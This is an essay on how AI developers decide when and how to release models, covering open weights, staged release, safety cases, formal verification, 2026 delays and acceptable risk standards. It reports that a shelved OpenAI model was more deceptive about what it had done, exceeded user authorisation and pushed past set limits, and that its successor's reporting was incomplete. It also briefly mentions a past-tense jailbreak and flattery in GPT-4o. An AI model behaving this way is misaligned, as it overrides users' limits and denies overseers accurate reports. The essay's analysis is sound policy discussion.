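A developer that discovers a problem after releasing a model's weights openly cannot stop it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can always publish a closed model's weights later, but cannot withdraw them once they are public. It recommends that developers of open models act on warning signs at lower levels of capability, because they cannot rely on access controls to reduce some of the risk.

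The framework is more credible on this point because one of the two organisations behind it is Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. The framework also gives arguments for openness. Hospitals can keep patients' data on their own machines, speakers of less common languages can adapt the model, and security teams can run it on their own systems to look for weaknesses. The largest models need expensive hardware and expertise, so at first mainly well-resourced attackers can make full use of them.

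A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, but can host the model first and publish the weights months later. The delay is most useful if testers spend it trying to remove the model's safeguards.

One developer's restraint may not help for long, though. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's October 2026 claim that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 nearly matched its own Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If it is right, holding back the most capable closed model gives defenders only months to prepare.

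### Experiments on the public

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. His *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) adapts the principles of medical research into 16 conditions for such experiments. Several are practical. There should be no other reasonable way to learn the same thing, somebody should monitor the risks and be willing to stop, and the scale should increase deliberately. Others protect the people involved, who should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to leave it. A democratically legitimate body should approve it, vulnerable people should have extra protection or not take part, and those responsible should reverse any harm or compensate for it.

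A typical chatbot release meets the practical conditions fairly well but the others poorly. The developer monitors the system and can withdraw it. But no public body approves the experiment, and people who never use the chatbot cannot opt out of it. A user who clicks "accept" has probably not read the terms, and a teenager with an eating disorder gets much the same system as everyone else.

Developers could reply that individual consent is impossible for any technology that affects bystanders. Nobody asks each pedestrian before a new model of car goes on the road. Van de Poel's conditions let approval by a legitimate body partly replace individual consent. California's permits for driverless cars come closer to meeting that condition than any chatbot release has, although bystanders still bear some of the risk, as when a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance.

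### Failures that were easy to find

Some developers call a failure unforeseeable when they did not look for it. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that debates about AI ethics too often assume that systems work as advertised. Many deployed systems fail at their basic task because of bad engineering, missing tests or exaggerated claims.

One example is MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched in October 2023 to explain the city's rules to business owners. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup found that it was wrongly telling people that employers could legally take a share of their workers' tips, that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, and Mayor Eric Adams defended it as a pilot.

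A few lawyers with a list of common questions could have found these errors in a morning, so MyCity did not meet van de Poel's requirement that there be no other reasonable way to learn. Instead, the errors emerged through a deployment that put business owners at risk, and their workers and tenants at greater risk.

Almost any failure looks easy to find in hindsight, so a fair standard for critics could be whether a competent person who knew only the system's purpose would have thought of the test. Such a person would clearly have thought to ask MyCity, a chatbot that explains business law, about tips. They probably would not have thought to put a dangerous request into the past tense to get around a refusal before researchers discovered that method. The flattery in GPT-4o is closer to the MyCity case, because staff had discussed the risk but the release process included no test for it.

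### Competition

Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Chief executive Dario Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but called it "not totally clear-cut".

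Competition raises $c$ for the developer. In the first example, the pilot is worth running as long as the delay costs less than about 45. If a rival would take 60 units' worth of customers during the delay, the company does better by skipping the pilot. But most of those customers would get a similar product from the rival, so the delay might still cost society only 2. Competition is therefore a weak argument against staging and a fairly strong one for rules that apply to every company. A commentary from Fudan University similarly argues that any pause in research should be collective and verifiable, because a single laboratory that stops falls behind without making the world much safer.

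### Safety cases and formal guarantees

Developers could instead be required to argue before deployment that a system is safe enough. Such an argument, called a safety case, divides its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and they extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

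Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument for AI. A developer can argue that:

- the system is not capable of causing a catastrophe;
- safeguards would stop it if it tried;
- it is capable of causing one but would not try;
- other AI advisers, which have themselves proved trustworthy, judge it to be safe.

A developer might claim that a chatbot on its servers will not help a novice make a biological weapon. If the chatbot lacks the knowledge, the developer can use the inability argument, supported by results from tests in which experts tried hard to draw that knowledge out. If a later model has the knowledge, the developer needs evidence that its filters work instead. Publishing the weights would make that evidence irrelevant, because users could remove the filters. Writing the argument down makes it easier to see when the evidence no longer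 supports the claim.

A safety case can also end up justifying a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record must be safe. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to make the same assumption about their models.

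Safety cases work well with staged release. A case for giving a model to 1,000 vetted users can be less demanding than a case for general access, and evidence from the first stage can support the argument for the next. But if a single use could cause the harm in question, the case for the first stage has to be as strong as the case for general access.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for stronger assurance for dangerous systems. Its approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of safety, and a verifier that proves the AI system will meet that definition in the modelled world, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it will not. For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how doses affect blood sugar, the safety definition would set a minimum blood sugar level, and the verifier would prove that the pump's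 doses could never take a modelled patient below it.

Such a proof would cover rare situations that no tester had tried, as long as the world model includes them. If the model leaves out how a fever changes the body's response to insulin, the patient may be unsafe even though the proof is valid. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody has models of biology or human society accurate enough for the most important threats, or is likely to have them soon. Supporters of such proofs can answer that a world model may include wide margins for uncertainty. That helps with an insulin pump, but for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, margins wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty might rule out nearly every useful answer.

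Formal guarantees are a realistic alternative for some software components and narrow control systems, but developers of general-purpose models currently have to choose between deploying on imperfect evidence and waiting.

### Models that companies held back in 2026

When a developer delays a release, people who would have benefited from the system go without it. The delay is worthwhile if the developer uses the time to learn something or to improve the safeguards. In the example, the delay itself lowers the value of a full release by 2, but if it also halves the chance of a bad system, the value rises overall from 40 to 68. If nothing changes during the delay, the value falls to 38.

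OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not publicly identify.

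The fault may have been partly a side effect of an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it becomes a problem when the agent tries to get past a limit that somebody set on purpose. OpenAI found the fault without releasing the model to the public, so the case also shows that tests can still catch a serious problem in a leading model.

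The company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, even though its system card acknowledged incomplete reporting, which sounds similar to one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The problem may have been milder this time. But without a published pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether the model had improved enough or the company had become more willing to accept the flaw.

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei estimates that the delay lost the company much of a lead of several months. In an essay on 30 November, he disclosed further delays. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" required (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for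 latest frontier model to address security*). It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring.

Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Business Today reports that the company is using the time to move well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and to set up restricted computers that make its models harder to steal.

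Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's training delay because nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one, and because Anthropic kept selling new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. It concedes that the company had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, though outsiders cannot judge how much it will improve safety.

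These decisions weaken the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, and Anthropic delayed its models, while both were competing hard. It is less clear whether a smaller company, or one further behind, could do the same without losing too much ground. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

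### How much remaining risk is acceptable

Amodei writes that developers can never reduce the risks of AI "to precisely zero" but can make them very small. Someone still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, add safeguards against those that remain, and give the organisations using the system the information they need. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "acceptable". Providers must also test the system against measures and thresholds they set beforehand, and consider whether it is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people. But the Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk.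 Providers judge this themselves, and for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, they also carry out the formal check that the system complies.

British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the Court of Appeal explained that a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

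Suppose a second check on a chatbot's medical answers would cost £3 million a year and prevent ten serious injuries, which the government values at £200,000 each. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the check because its cost exceeds its £2 million benefit. Under ALARP, the law sets no exact ratio, but the company would probably have to add the check because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

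In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public is normally intolerable, whatever the benefits, and that a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. ALARP applies between these limits. The Executive also suggests that an accident killing 50 or more people should have a yearly probability of no more than one in 5,000.

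These numbers do not transfer easily to AI. An annual risk of death of one in a million seems negligible for the 10,000 neighbours of a chemical plant, but it would mean 700 deaths a year among the 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week. The limit for large accidents is more relevant to catastrophic misuse, but a developer would struggle to show that it had met the limit, because no feasible test can measure so small a probability. ALARP is still useful without a precise figure, because a regulator can ask which precautions a company considered, what each would have cost and why it rejected them. New York, for example, would have found it hard to argue that asking MyCity about tips was not reasonably practicable.

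The companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models mostly set their own criteria, and they can change them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntary. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had dropped that commitment by the time it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define capability thresholds for the fourth level, although these were less detailed than what it had originally promised. Revising a policy after experience can be sensible, but when the same company writes the rule, applies it and profits from the release, it is hard for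 outsiders to tell whether the company changed the rule because of what it had learned or to make the release easier.

Amodei now wants regulators to have the power to stop the training or deployment of models that do not meet safety requirements. He also proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the idea but doubts that risk reports and audits will constrain a company that only wants to appear compliant. thezvi also complains that Amodei asserts, without adequate argument, that AI can be built safely.

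The people at risk mostly take no part in these decisions. California, for example, included some of them by letting San Francisco's transport agency submit its evidence about stalled Waymos to the state commission that regulates the service.
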